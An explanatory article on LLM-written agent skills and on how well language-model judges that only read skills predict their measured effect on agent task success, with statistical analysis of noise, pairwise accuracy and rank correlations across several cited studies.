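# Why language-model judges prefer fluent but less useful procedures, and how rubrics built from measured results can correct them

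## What is a generated procedure, and who judges it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, until it has a finished spreadsheet, a software fix or an answer. Models tend to have a lot of general knowledge about a field but less about how its specialists do a particular job. One remedy is to give the agent a short written procedure, usually called a *skill*, to load while it works. People wrote the first skills by hand. Language models now write them too, and often judge which are best by reading them.

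Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the common format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). It compared a skill to an onboarding guide for a new hire, and made the format an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the standard's reference document, requires that file to open with a name of at most 64 characters and a description, of at most 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any layout. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run, reference documents and templates, but *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60% of some 767,000 public skills consisted of SKILL.md alone. The median instruction file was about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or roughly two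 pages.

An agent loads a skill in stages because it can hold only a limited amount of text at once. At startup it sees only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. It opens a skill's body only if it decides the skill looks relevant, and it can then open the skill's other files. Anthropic gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. When a user wants a form filled in, Claude opens the skill, finds a pointer to a separate file about forms, reads that file, and can run a bundled script that extracts the form's fields.

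### How a model writes one

Anthropic suggested producing skills informally by working on a task with Claude, then asking it to write down what succeeded and which mistakes kept coming up. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated a deliberately bare version of that idea in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. In their terms, the *target* is the agent model that will eventually use the skill. The target first attempts a set of practice tasks. Each full attempt at one task is a *rollout*, and its log records every step and whether the attempt succeeded.

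The *extractor* is the model that reads those logs and writes the skill. It can be the same model as the target or a different one. It takes one log at a time and identifies up to three patterns in it, which are things to repeat if the attempt succeeded and things to avoid if it failed. Huang and colleagues told the extractor to leave out file names, error messages and other details specific to the task. The extractor then merges the patterns in batches of ten, removing duplicates and generalising, until one list remains. It turns that list into a skill of at most 3,000 characters. The researchers paste the skill into the target's standing instructions, with a note that it is an optional aid, and test the target on tasks it has not seen.

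The writing process never tests the advice. The extractor selects what is important in each log and what to keep in each merge, and the only automatic checks are for format and length. If the extractor identifies the wrong cause for a failed attempt, that error goes into the skill, worded as confidently as everything else.

### Why people judge skills by reading them

The direct way to find out whether a skill works is to run an agent with it and without it, but this takes a lot of computation and preparation. Li and colleagues use 87 tasks and attempt each one three times, which makes 261 rollouts for one agent without skills and another 261 with them. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, tested about 500 skills for Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry. They had 19 combinations of agent and model attempt about 1,000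 tasks, with and without the skill, for a total of some 38,000 rollouts. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, recorded that an agent working with human-written skills used 590,000 tokens, apparently per attempt. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCT*, point out that someone also has to build the tasks and set up the environments first.

Li and colleagues counted around two million skills in public collections, though some are probably duplicates across sources. That is too many to test by running agents on each one, so the evaluation falls to an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or compares texts. The judges discussed here read skills but never run them. Reading two skills of median length takes about 2,400 tokens and one model call.

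Judges are commonly asked either to choose between two skills or to score one. In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two skills and picks the better one. Huang and colleagues used the prompt "Which skill document will produce better agent performance?" and allowed no ties. In scoring, the judge sees one skill and rates it, for example from 0 to 10 for how clear the instructions are. Scores depend on the judge. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) ran three judge models over the same 145 skills at Nvidia. The strictest and most lenient judges were about 1.5 points apart on the ten-point scale, although the ranking of the skills mostly held. A pairwise choice avoids this problem because only the order counts, but the judge has to pick a winner even when both skills are bad.

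Either kind of judge can use a *rubric*, a list of criteria called *dimensions*. For example, the rubric of Kevin and colleagues includes the line "Are specific failure modes and the agent's response to each described?" A judge without a rubric relies on its own idea of a good skill.

The criteria come mostly from ideas about good documentation. Kevin and colleagues include clarity, completeness and a professional tone. Li and colleagues gave up to three points each for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and took the skills for their benchmark from those scoring at least 9 out of 12. So they chose skills partly by their text, even though their project exists to run them. These criteria are sensible for a document, but reading more documents can't show whether they have much to do with an agent finishing its task.

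Of the 145 skills Kevin and colleagues tested, 86.2% passed the LLM judge and 94.5% passed a set of fixed rules about structure, such as whether the required fields were present, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They conclude that reading does not converge on a single notion of quality. That conclusion seems right but is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that counts missing fields and a judge of clarity measure different things by design, and neither score comes from an agent doing a task. *SkillEval* (2026), by contrast, reports a strong association between quality signals taken from the document alone and performance on later tasks.

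### How much the choice matters

A poor judge can do real damage because some skills help much more than others. Li and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this difference. They tested 18 combinations of model and *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools and files) on the same tasks, with no skills and with human-curated skills. Automatic tests decided whether each attempt passed. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Some tasks changed far more. The pass rate on a task that involved estimating flood risk from river data rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with a skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses as its standard.

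Li and colleagues added another condition for three of the combinations. The model wrote its own skills, and a fresh session of the same model then worked with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skill | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

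All three did worse with their own skills than with none, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. (Older accounts such as *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, give a drop of 1.3 points. That figure belongs to the benchmark's first version, with 86 tasks and seven agent set-ups.)

The table's results can't be generalized to all model-written skills, because the models wrote these before solving anything and were told not to solve the task, so they had no record of successes and failures to draw on. The content of the skills also doesn't fully explain the scores. Li and colleagues audited a handful of logs and found that ten of twelve from the Codex and Gemini runs showed no sign that the agent had opened the skill, while in some Claude Code runs writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. An unopened skill should leave the score roughly unchanged, so the audit does not fully explain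 why the Codex and Gemini scores fell so far.

Skills written from records of attempts do better. Huang and colleagues found that these skills improved performance in about three quarters of the extractor-target pairings they tried and worsened it in the rest. When a skill makes the target perform worse than it would with no skill, the effect is called *negative transfer*.

Li and colleagues found that even curated skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. The drops are small, and some may well be noise. The largest, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer passes in 54 attempts. Still, the explanations are plausible. In the logs, Li and colleagues saw skills that prescribed a heavy method where a light one would do, displaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself, or sent the agent to a tool it could not debug. These procedures were correct in principle but did not suit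 the task.

*OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 widely downloaded public skills for jobs such as making slides and charts, and found that many did not consistently improve the agent's results. Part of the reason is that agents opened the skill in only about 48% of cases. Explicitly telling them to use it raised that to 94%, but they still skipped some of the prescribed steps.

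A skill can read well and work badly, which makes it hard to judge from its text. In one task from Li and colleagues, the agent had to work out the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The model that wrote the skill warned of a "critical gotcha", that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and supplied a script that converted them. In two attempts, the agent ran the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, though every other step was correct. The human-curated skill for the same task carried the opposite warning. (The mass was wrong by the test used at the time, which the maintainers later changed to accept the millimetre reading as well.) The flawed skill was specific, anticipated a mistake and came with working code, all of which a careful reviewer would normally count in its favour. The error could be found only by checking the data. This is only one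 case, but when Huang and colleagues tested more generally whether a judge with no rubric could pick the more useful skill, its choices were no better than chance.

### Text, conduct and outcome

"Quality" can therefore refer to at least three things, and Zhong and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure them separately. An LLM judge scores the text of a skill on how many key points it covers, whether an agent could execute it as written, and whether it is safe. A second score, for the agent's behavior, measures how closely its steps match those of a successful rollout and how many of the supplied skills it used. To measure the outcome, the benchmark runs an automatic pass/fail test on the result and counts the tokens the agent used.

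Zhong and colleagues compared four ways of having a model write skills. In *one-shot*, the model writes the skill in a single pass. In *self feedback*, it tries the task with its skill and then revises the skill. In *teacher feedback*, it can ask questions of an expert that has access to human-written skills. *Skill creator* is a multi-stage procedure adapted from Anthropic's. The averages below, on scales of 0 to 100, cover skills written by six models, and the same agent did the tasks in every case.

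| Method | Text: coverage | Text: executability | Conduct: skills used | Outcome: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill creator | 41.1 | 47.6 | 84.5 | 27.3 |
| Teacher feedback | 40.1 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 27.5 |
| One-shot | 37.3 | 45.7 | 71.0 | 30.4 |
| Self feedback | 36.6 | 43.7 | 66.9 | 31.1 |

The four methods rank in the same order on both text scores and in exactly the reverse order on pass rate. Four methods with less than four points between the best and worst are too little evidence to conclude that better text causes worse results. Human-written skills had by far the highest coverage, at 92.8, and the highest pass rate, at 74.5% against 10.2% with no skill. But their high coverage was nearly automatic, because the judge drew its key points partly from those same skills.

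Skill-creator's skills had the best text scores, and the agent used far more of them than of any other method's, but it passed the fewest tasks with them. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the skills' content, because frequent use does not help when a skill fails to capture the logic of the task.

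## How is a judge's accuracy measured against task results?

To mark a judge's choice right or wrong, researchers need an answer key that doesn't come from reading the texts being judged. Huang and colleagues made one by running agents with 150 skills and recording how much each skill changed the agent's score. The judge then chose which of two skills had done better, based only on their texts. Part of this answer key is reliable and part is close to guesswork, which limits what any accuracy figure can mean.

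### Building the answer key

The study covers five domains. In ALFWorld, agents do household chores in a simulated home, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. In SpreadsheetBench they edit Excel files, and in SWE-bench Verified they fix real software. In SEAL-0 they answer questions that take several web searches, and in BFCL-v4 they complete tasks that require the right sequence of calls to software functions.

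Six models served as targets: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-9B. The first five also served as extractors. Qwen3.5-9B did not, because it could not reliably follow the format for writing skills.

Huang and colleagues split each domain's tasks into equal practice and test halves, using the same split for every combination of target and extractor. Each target attempted the practice half, and each of the five extractors wrote one skill from the target's logs. The same target then attempted the test half with each skill and with no skill. The researchers ran every test three times, including the one with no skill, and averaged the scores.

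The *downstream utility* of a skill, written Δ, is the difference between the two averages:

Δ = target's score with the skill − target's score without it

It is in percentage points. A positive Δ means that the skill helped, and a negative one is negative transfer. Six targets, five extractors and five domains give 150 values, of which 112 are gains, 37 (25%) are losses and one is exactly zero. The losses are unevenly spread:

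| Domain | Test tasks (approx.) | Average Δ | Lowest and highest Δ | Skills that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | +0.5 | −3.48, +7.46 | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| SEAL-0 | 134 | +2.3 | −5.72, +10.70 | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| BFCL-v4 | 238 | +2.9 | −4.34, +8.12 | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| SpreadsheetBench | 200 | +3.6 | −3.50, +14.66 | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 250 | +2.1 | −1.60, +4.67 | 4 of 30 (13%) |

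We can infer the task counts from the scores because each additional successful attempt raises a score by a fixed amount. In ALFWorld that amount is about 0.25 points, which is consistent with three runs of 134 tasks.

The average gain was highest in SpreadsheetBench, but gains varied a lot there too. Each row below is a target, and each column is an extractor, the model that wrote the skill. The columns are ordered from highest average Δ to lowest.

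| Target | No skill | Gemini Flash-Lite | Gemini Pro | Qwen-35B | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.17% | +14.66 | +14.00 | +6.33 | +9.00 | +4.33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.33% | +4.50 | +3.67 | +1.00 | +2.50 | +0.34 |
| Gemini Pro | 35.83% | +5.33 | +6.50 | +5.83 | −2.67 | −0.50 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 25.00% | +6.17 | +1.50 | +7.33 | +1.83 | +2.67 |
| Qwen-35B | 23.83% | +3.34 | +0.17 | −3.50 | +5.50 | +2.00 |
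| Qwen-9B | 13.67% | +1.16 | −1.17 | +3.00 | +3.16 | +1.16 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score without a skill, but the skills it wrote were the least useful on average (+1.67). The much smaller Flash-Lite wrote the most useful ones (+5.86). Gains also varied by target model. GPT-5.4 gained 9.7 points on average across the five skills written for it, while Qwen-9B gained 1.5.

### From gains to pairs

Because Δ depends so much on the target and domain, Huang and colleagues compared only skills for the same target in the same domain. The *utility gap* between two such skills, δ, is the absolute difference between their Δ values. Both values subtract the same no-skill score, so it cancels out and δ is the difference between the target's scores with the two skills. If a target happened to do unusually well in its no-skill runs, all five of its Δ values would be too low, but the gaps used to test the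 judge would stay the same. Such luck may explain some of the losses in ALFWorld, where three targets account for 12 of the 14.

The judge, GPT-5.4, received a one-sentence description of the domain and the two skill texts in random order. It voted nine times on each pair. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the majority of votes went to the skill with the higher Δ. Random guessing would score 50%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) notes, for a similar measure, that a judge scoring below 50% tends to reverse the correct order.

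For example, with GPT-5.4 as the target on SpreadsheetBench, it passed 223 of 600 attempts (37.17%) without a skill. It passed 311 (51.83%) with the skill written by Flash-Lite, so Δ is +14.66, and 249 (41.50%) with the skill it wrote for itself, so Δ is +4.33. The gap δ between the two skills is 10.33 points. The judge gets this pair right if at least five of the nine votes go to Flash-Lite's skill.

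Pairwise accuracy counts a pair the same way even when both skills are harmful. For Qwen-9B in ALFWorld, one skill lowered performance by 1.24 points and another by 2.99. The judge is correct if it picks the first, although the agent did better with neither. A judge could therefore have perfect pairwise accuracy and still be no help in deciding whether to install a skill.

Five skills form ten pairs, so the 30 combinations of target and domain could supply 300 pairs. Huang and colleagues dropped pairs with a gap of 0.5 points or less, because they considered the order unreliable, and kept 151. The Δ table has about 261 pairs above that cut-off, but only 153 come from ALFWorld, SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench. Since 153 is close to 151, the judge test probably covered just those three domains. The researchers later used the same three domains to test skills written with a rubric.

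Repeated voting removes some of the randomness in a judge's answers, but not a consistent preference for the wrong kind of text. If nine independent votes on a pair each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 27% of the time, so voting lowers the accuracy of a judge that is usually wrong. Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily solve this. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that models with overlapping training data can agree for the same wrong reason. On their five benchmarks, majority votes by panels of 5 to 17 models were wrong 19% to 37% of the time.

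### How reliable is the measured order?

An ALFWorld pair stays in the test even if one skill led to only three more successes than the other out of 402 attempts, a difference that chance alone can easily produce.

An agent doesn't do the same thing every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and its best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. In one case, two runs of the same model on the same bug were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task. Both runs used temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable.

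The other reason is the choice of tasks, because a different set of 200 spreadsheet tasks might suit a different skill. This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to use the skill on new work, and running the same tasks again can't reduce it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb that covers both. If two models attempt the same N tasks once each and pass a share p of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

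√(p(1 − p)/N)

For GPT-5.4 on SpreadsheetBench, a pass rate (p) of 0.37 on 200 tasks (N) gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Averaging three runs reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of tasks, so the total lies between 2.0 and 3.4 points. Wang found that variation between runs is usually the larger source. The model should also struggle with many of the same tasks whichever of two skills it is given, so the true figure is probably nearer 2.0.

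The same calculation for all five domains gives a lower figure of 1.8 to 2.5 points and an upper figure of 3.1 to 4.2. These apply to both Δ and the gap between two skills, since each of these is a difference between two scores on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues report a median standard deviation of 1.5 points for one run of 500 tasks. That implies an error of about 1.7 points for the difference between two three-run averages on 250 tasks, close to the lower figure of 1.8 that the rule of thumb gives for SWE-bench.

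If two skills truly differ by 0.5 points and the standard error is 2 points, the measurement puts them in the right order only about 60% of the time. The true difference would have to be about 2.6 points for the order to be right 90% of the time. More runs would help, but Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on 500 tasks takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

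The cut-off of 0.5 points removes only the most obvious ties. Even with the lower error figures, only about 37 of the 153 pairs differ by more than two standard errors. A stricter cut-off would have made the key more reliable but left few pairs to test the judge on. The measured share of skills that lowered the score, 25%, is also uncertain. Only two or three of those 37 losses exceed two standard errors, so the share of truly harmful skills could be quite different.

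For most targets, however, the differences in SpreadsheetBench scores between extractors are larger than the noise between repeated runs. Huang and colleagues measured how much each of six targets' scores changed when they swapped the extractor and when they reran the same test. For five targets, swapping the extractor changed the score 1.3 to 4.5 times as much as rerunning the test. For Qwen-9B, it changed the score only 0.83 times as much.

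### What errors in the key do to accuracy

Let r be the probability that the measured order of two skills is the true one, and a the probability that the judge identifies the true order. The judge agrees with the key when both are right or when both are wrong:

observed accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of chance variation in the test runs, which is reasonable because the judge never sees those runs. If a good judge picks the better procedure 80% of the time (a = 0.8) and the test results identify it 60% of the time (r = 0.6), the judge's observed accuracy is 0.48 + 0.08, or 56%, so it looks barely better than chance. If r is 0.9, observed accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%.

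Rearranging the formula makes the effect clearer:

observed accuracy − ½ = (2r − 1)(a − ½)

Errors in the key move a judge's measured accuracy closer to 50%. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its true size when r is 0.6, and to four fifths when r is 0.9. This raises the scores of judges that are worse than chance and lowers the scores of those that are better. Noise can therefore make a useful judge look useless, but as long as r is above one half, it can make a useful judge look worse than chance only by a fluke in a small sample.

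It also limits the highest score a judge can get, since a perfect judge agrees with the key only as often as the key is right. In the noisiest scenario in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), a classifier that was right 99% of the time scored only 0.88 against the majority vote of five simulated human raters.

How high is the ceiling here? *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) derives a formula for the chance that a noisy comparison gives the true order, which applies equally to measured scores:

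r = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

Here ρ is the correlation between true and measured gaps, and the formula assumes that the true gaps and the noise are normally distributed. ρ can be estimated from the spread of Δ values within each target, after subtracting the spread that noise alone would cause. With the lower error figures, r is about 0.87 for SpreadsheetBench and 0.67 for SWE-bench. In ALFWorld, skills for the same target differ by no more than reruns of a single skill would, so r may not be far above 0.5.

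A perfect judge would then score about 70% across the three domains combined. This estimate rests on a rule of thumb and pools six quite different targets, so the true ceiling could be several points higher or lower. Even so, 100% is the wrong standard for a judge in this test. The ceiling is much higher for pairs at least 5 points apart, because their measured order is very likely right.

### Pairs that share a skill

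If the 151 pairs were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be about 4 points. They are not independent, because each of the five skills for a target appears in up to four pairs. If Flash-Lite's skill for GPT-5.4 had lucky test runs, its Δ is too high in all four. If the judge dislikes that skill's style, it will probably vote against it in all four, and that one preference will be counted as four separate mistakes.

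The three domains contain 18 groups of five skills. If the verdicts within each group were perfectly correlated, the test would have only 18 independent results, and the standard error would be about 12 points. The actual standard error must be between 4 and 12 points.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. Here that would mean drawing 18 groups at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the accuracy, and doing this thousands of times to see how much the accuracy varies. Even this may understate the uncertainty, because the same five extractors wrote the skills in every group, so a judge that favors one extractor's writing style will do so in all 18.

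The pairs with the widest gaps have the most reliable order, but they also repeat each other most. About 20 pairs in the Δ table for these domains are at least 5 points apart. Of these, 18 come from SpreadsheetBench, and 12 come from two targets there, GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro. For GPT-5.4, each of the two better skills is paired with each of the three worse ones. For Gemini Pro, each of the three better skills is paired with each of the two worse ones.

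### Rank correlation and the first choice

Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether the two skills are 0.6 points apart or 10. *Kendall's rank correlation* is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It therefore contains the same information as pairwise accuracy on a different scale, as Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.5. *Spearman's rank correlation* squares the distance between each skill's rank and its correct rank, so one large misplacement lowers the score more than several small ones. Another measure considers only the skill a judge ranks first.

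Three imaginary judges show the difference. Each ranks the five SpreadsheetBench skills for GPT-5.4. This example treats the measured order of the skills as the true one: Flash-Lite, Gemini Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-35B, GPT-5.4.

| Judge's mistake | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall | Spearman | Δ of first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the top two and the bottom two | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | +14.00 |
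| Puts the third-best skill first | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | +9.00 |
| Puts the worst skill third | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | +14.66 |

All three have the same pairwise accuracy, but someone who installs the second judge's favourite gives up more than 5 points.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. A judge's overall ranking was worse when more of its mistakes fell on pairs that were far apart. They also had six real models judge school texts and student essays, showing each pair in both orders. The quality of a model's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with its consistency on the pairs that were furthest apart, compared with 0.25 for the closest pairs. They recommend reporting results by the size of the gap, as Huang and colleagues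 do.

Thompson and colleagues use another measure, soft pairwise accuracy, which scores how closely the judge's confidence matches that of the reference measurement instead of marking each judgment right or wrong. A judge with high confidence about a near-tie loses credit even if it picks the winner. On machine translation data, this measure distinguished 31% more pairs of evaluation methods than ordinary pairwise accuracy did. Applied to skills, it would distinguish a 5–4 vote from a 9–0 vote, which a simple majority treats the same.

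For someone who needs only one skill, the most relevant measure is how well the judge's first choice performs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* on 23 tasks with three combinations of model and harness. They defined Δ as Huang and colleagues do and also ran everything three times. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 read 50 public skills and ranked them by relevance, and the agents then tried the top five. In 42 of the 69 cases, all five had the same pass rate, so the choice made no difference. In 16 of the other 27, at least one lower-ranked skill beat the first choice.

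Cheng and colleagues then reranked the same five skills by how many of a task's required operations each one supported. The pass rate of the first choice rose by 4.35 percentage points for two of the combinations and by 5.80 for the third, or three to four more passes in the 69 attempts per combination. This measure ignores most of the data because it counts only the first choice, so it needs many more tasks than pairwise accuracy to give an equally firm result.

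## Do language-model judges pick the more useful procedure?

Given no criteria, GPT-5.4 picked the skill with the higher measured gain in 46.4% of the 151 pairs that Huang and colleagues showed it. That is 70 pairs, five or six fewer than guessing would get on average. When the two skills' gains differed by 5 points or more, it picked the better one only 15.8% of the time. This leaves two claims to check: that the judge is no better than chance, and that it tends to pick the worse skill when the difference is large.

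### All 151 pairs

If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall accuracy would be 38.6% to 54.3%. This includes 50%, so Huang and colleagues are right that the result is indistinguishable from random choice. Because many pairs share a skill, the real interval is wider and could be about 23% to 70%.

Noise in the answer key would also probably limit even a perfect judge to about 70% accuracy. If we correct for that and assume the judge is equally good on every pair, a measured accuracy of 54.3% would mean that it identifies the truly better skill about 61% of the time. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-5.4 was not a reliable judge of these skills, though it doesn't rule out that GPT-5.4 was slightly better than chance.

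### The pairs with the widest gaps

Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell as the gap between the skills grew, down to 15.8% for gaps of at least 5 points. They do not give the number of pairs behind that figure, but it was probably 19, because 3 out of 19 is 15.8% and no other fraction with a denominator below 38 rounds to the same value.

Counting the pairs in their table of gains leads to almost the same number, if the judge test covered the three domains that best fit the total of 151:

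| Domain | Pairs more than 0.5 points apart | Pairs at least 5 points apart | Targets in the wide pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 51 | 1 | GPT-5.4 (1) |
| SpreadsheetBench | 56 | 18 | GPT-5.4 (6), Gemini Pro (6), Qwen-35B (4), Gemini Flash-Lite (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46 | 1 | Gemini Pro (1) |
| Total | 153 | 20 | |

The count gives two pairs too many overall and 20 wide pairs instead of 19. One of the 20 has a gap of exactly 5.00 points (14.00 against 9.00), so a rounding error in a computer's subtraction could exclude it. All five domains would give 55 wide pairs, and no whole number out of 55 comes to 15.8%. Three right out of 19 is therefore the likely result, though Huang and colleagues do not confirm it.

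If so, GPT-5.4 got 67 of the other 132 pairs right, or 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The whole shortfall below 50% then comes from the wide pairs.

The chance that a guesser would get three or fewer of the 19 pairs right depends on whether the pairs are independent. If they were, that chance would be only about 0.2%, and the 95% interval for the judge's accuracy would be 5.5% to 37.6%. But the 19 pairs come from just six combinations of target and domain. If the judge got either every pair right or every pair wrong within each combination, the test would amount to six coin tosses, some worth more pairs than others, and a guesser would do this badly about 11% of the time. The true probability is probably between 0.2% and 11%.

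Even the 11% holds only if the six combinations are independent, and they may not be. In 12 of the 20 wide pairs, a GPT model wrote the worse skill and a Gemini or Qwen model wrote the better one, so a single preference for GPT-written skills could explain most of the mistakes. Huang and colleagues also divided the pairs into groups, and this group gave the most extreme result. Extreme results tend to shrink when someone repeats the test.

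However, errors in the answer key can't explain an accuracy as low as 15.8%, because they are rare for gaps this wide and would pull it towards 50%.

A more serious worry is that the order of the skills may depend on how the agent runs. In the main experiment, the spreadsheet agent wrote Python scripts for a fixed program to execute. Huang and colleagues also tried some spreadsheet skills in Claude Code and Codex, which are interactive agent programs from Anthropic and OpenAI. With GPT-5.4 as the target, the order of the three skills they retested reversed:

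| Model that wrote the skill | Gain with Python scripts | Gain in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.00 | −5.5 |
| Qwen-35B | +6.33 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.33 | +4.0 |

Assuming both columns refer to the same skill texts, which seems likely, a judge that preferred GPT-5.4's skill to GPT-5.4-mini's would be wrong in the first set-up and right in the second. The Codex scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a single run of 200 tasks, so the half-point difference between the other two skills is not meaningful. The 14.5-point swing for GPT-5.4-mini's skill is harder to dismiss. The retest left out the two Gemini-written skills, which were the better ones in all six of GPT-5.4's wide spreadsheet pairs, so it is unclear whether their advantage would hold in Codex.

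"Inverted" fairly describes the results for these 19 pairs. GPT-5.4 might well make the same mistakes with other spreadsheet skills from the same models, run in the same way. Only two of the wide pairs come from outside SpreadsheetBench, so there is very little evidence that it would make them in other kinds of work.

### Nvidia's comparison of reading and running

The closest independent check comes from Kevin and colleagues, who built a system at Nvidia called ACES (Agentic Continuous Evaluation of Skills). It scores a skill by reading it, then runs agents with and without the skill. Their evaluation covered 145 skills from Nvidia's internal repositories and public catalogues, most of which dealt with system access, deployment, platforms or data infrastructure.

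The judge reads one skill's SKILL.md file, any scripts and the results of the automatic structural checks, then scores the skill from 0 to 10 on each of these criteria:

| Criterion | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Description clarity | One reading of the description is enough to know what the skill does |
| Instruction clarity | An agent new to the skill could follow the steps in order |
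| Example quality | The examples match the range of requests an agent will get |
| Documentation completeness | The skill explains its scripts, inputs and expected results |
| Scope definition | The limits of the skill are explicit |
| Professional tone | The writing is direct, without marketing language or hedging |
| Trigger simulation | A realistic request would lead an agent to the skill |
| Workflow completeness | The order of steps, the error paths and the clean-up are all present |
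| Error handling | The skill names specific failures and a response to each |
| Structural coherence | The structural checks agree with what the judge sees (only for skills with extra files) |

The structural checks are about 50 fixed rules on things like the length of the description, whether the skill's name matches its folder, and whether it has a troubleshooting section.

In the live runs, each test case has a request, a reference answer and a list of observable actions the agent should take. Some requests name the skill, some only describe a situation where it would help, and some are requests for which the agent shouldn't use it. The agent attempts each case both with and without the skill available, while any other skills in its workspace stay the same. Kevin and colleagues used four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Terminus-2.

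Every attempt then receives six scores from 0 to 1, for security, correct use of the skill, efficiency, accuracy of the answer, whether the agent achieved the goal, and the share of expected behaviors it showed. The *Skill Lift* is the average difference between the two attempts. Across 947 cases covering 58 skills, the average score rose from 0.533 without the skill to 0.746 with it, a lift of 0.213. The lift was positive in 689 cases, zero in 171 and negative in 87.

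The skills usually helped, but the judge's scores did not predict which ones helped most. For the 62 skills with both kinds of score, the rank correlation between the judge's score and the lift was −0.03 (95% interval −0.27 to 0.22). The structural checks did no better, with a correlation of −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.23).

If we assume that both scores are normally distributed, the judge's correlation converts to a pairwise accuracy of roughly 49%, with an interval from 41% to 58%. This is close to the overall result of Huang and colleagues, but there is no sign of inversion here. Kevin and colleagues interpret their result as the absence of a useful relationship, not as evidence of a negative one.

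One of their examples, a skill for a company workflow that produces files in several steps, passed both reviews, with 82.8 out of 100 for structure and 75 from the judge. In one harness, however, the agent did worse with the skill than without it, by 0.07 on accuracy, 0.17 on achieving the goal and 0.33 on expected behaviors. The log showed that the skill lacked guidance on checking whether an operation had finished and on retrying it. The judge had passed the skill even though error handling was one of the judge's criteria.

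Another example is a public skill for preparing agent transcripts. It passed all 11 checks in a review and scored 89 out of 100 for quality, but the review skipped the security scan. In a single trial, the skill's script left a fake Nvidia access key planted as a test in an intermediate file, and the agent removed the key only from the final version. Accuracy scores were perfect with and without the skill, so only inspecting the intermediate file revealed the problem.

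The near-zero correlation has several weaknesses as evidence about judges. The lift partly measures whether the agent used the skill. Correct use, expected behaviors and efficiency account for about 70% of the average lift, and an agent without the skill can't earn credit for opening it. Accuracy rose by 0.14 and goal achievement by 0.22, but the published correlations use the overall lift, not these two outcomes alone. Language models also grade three of the six measures, and Kevin and colleagues have not checked those grades against human ones.

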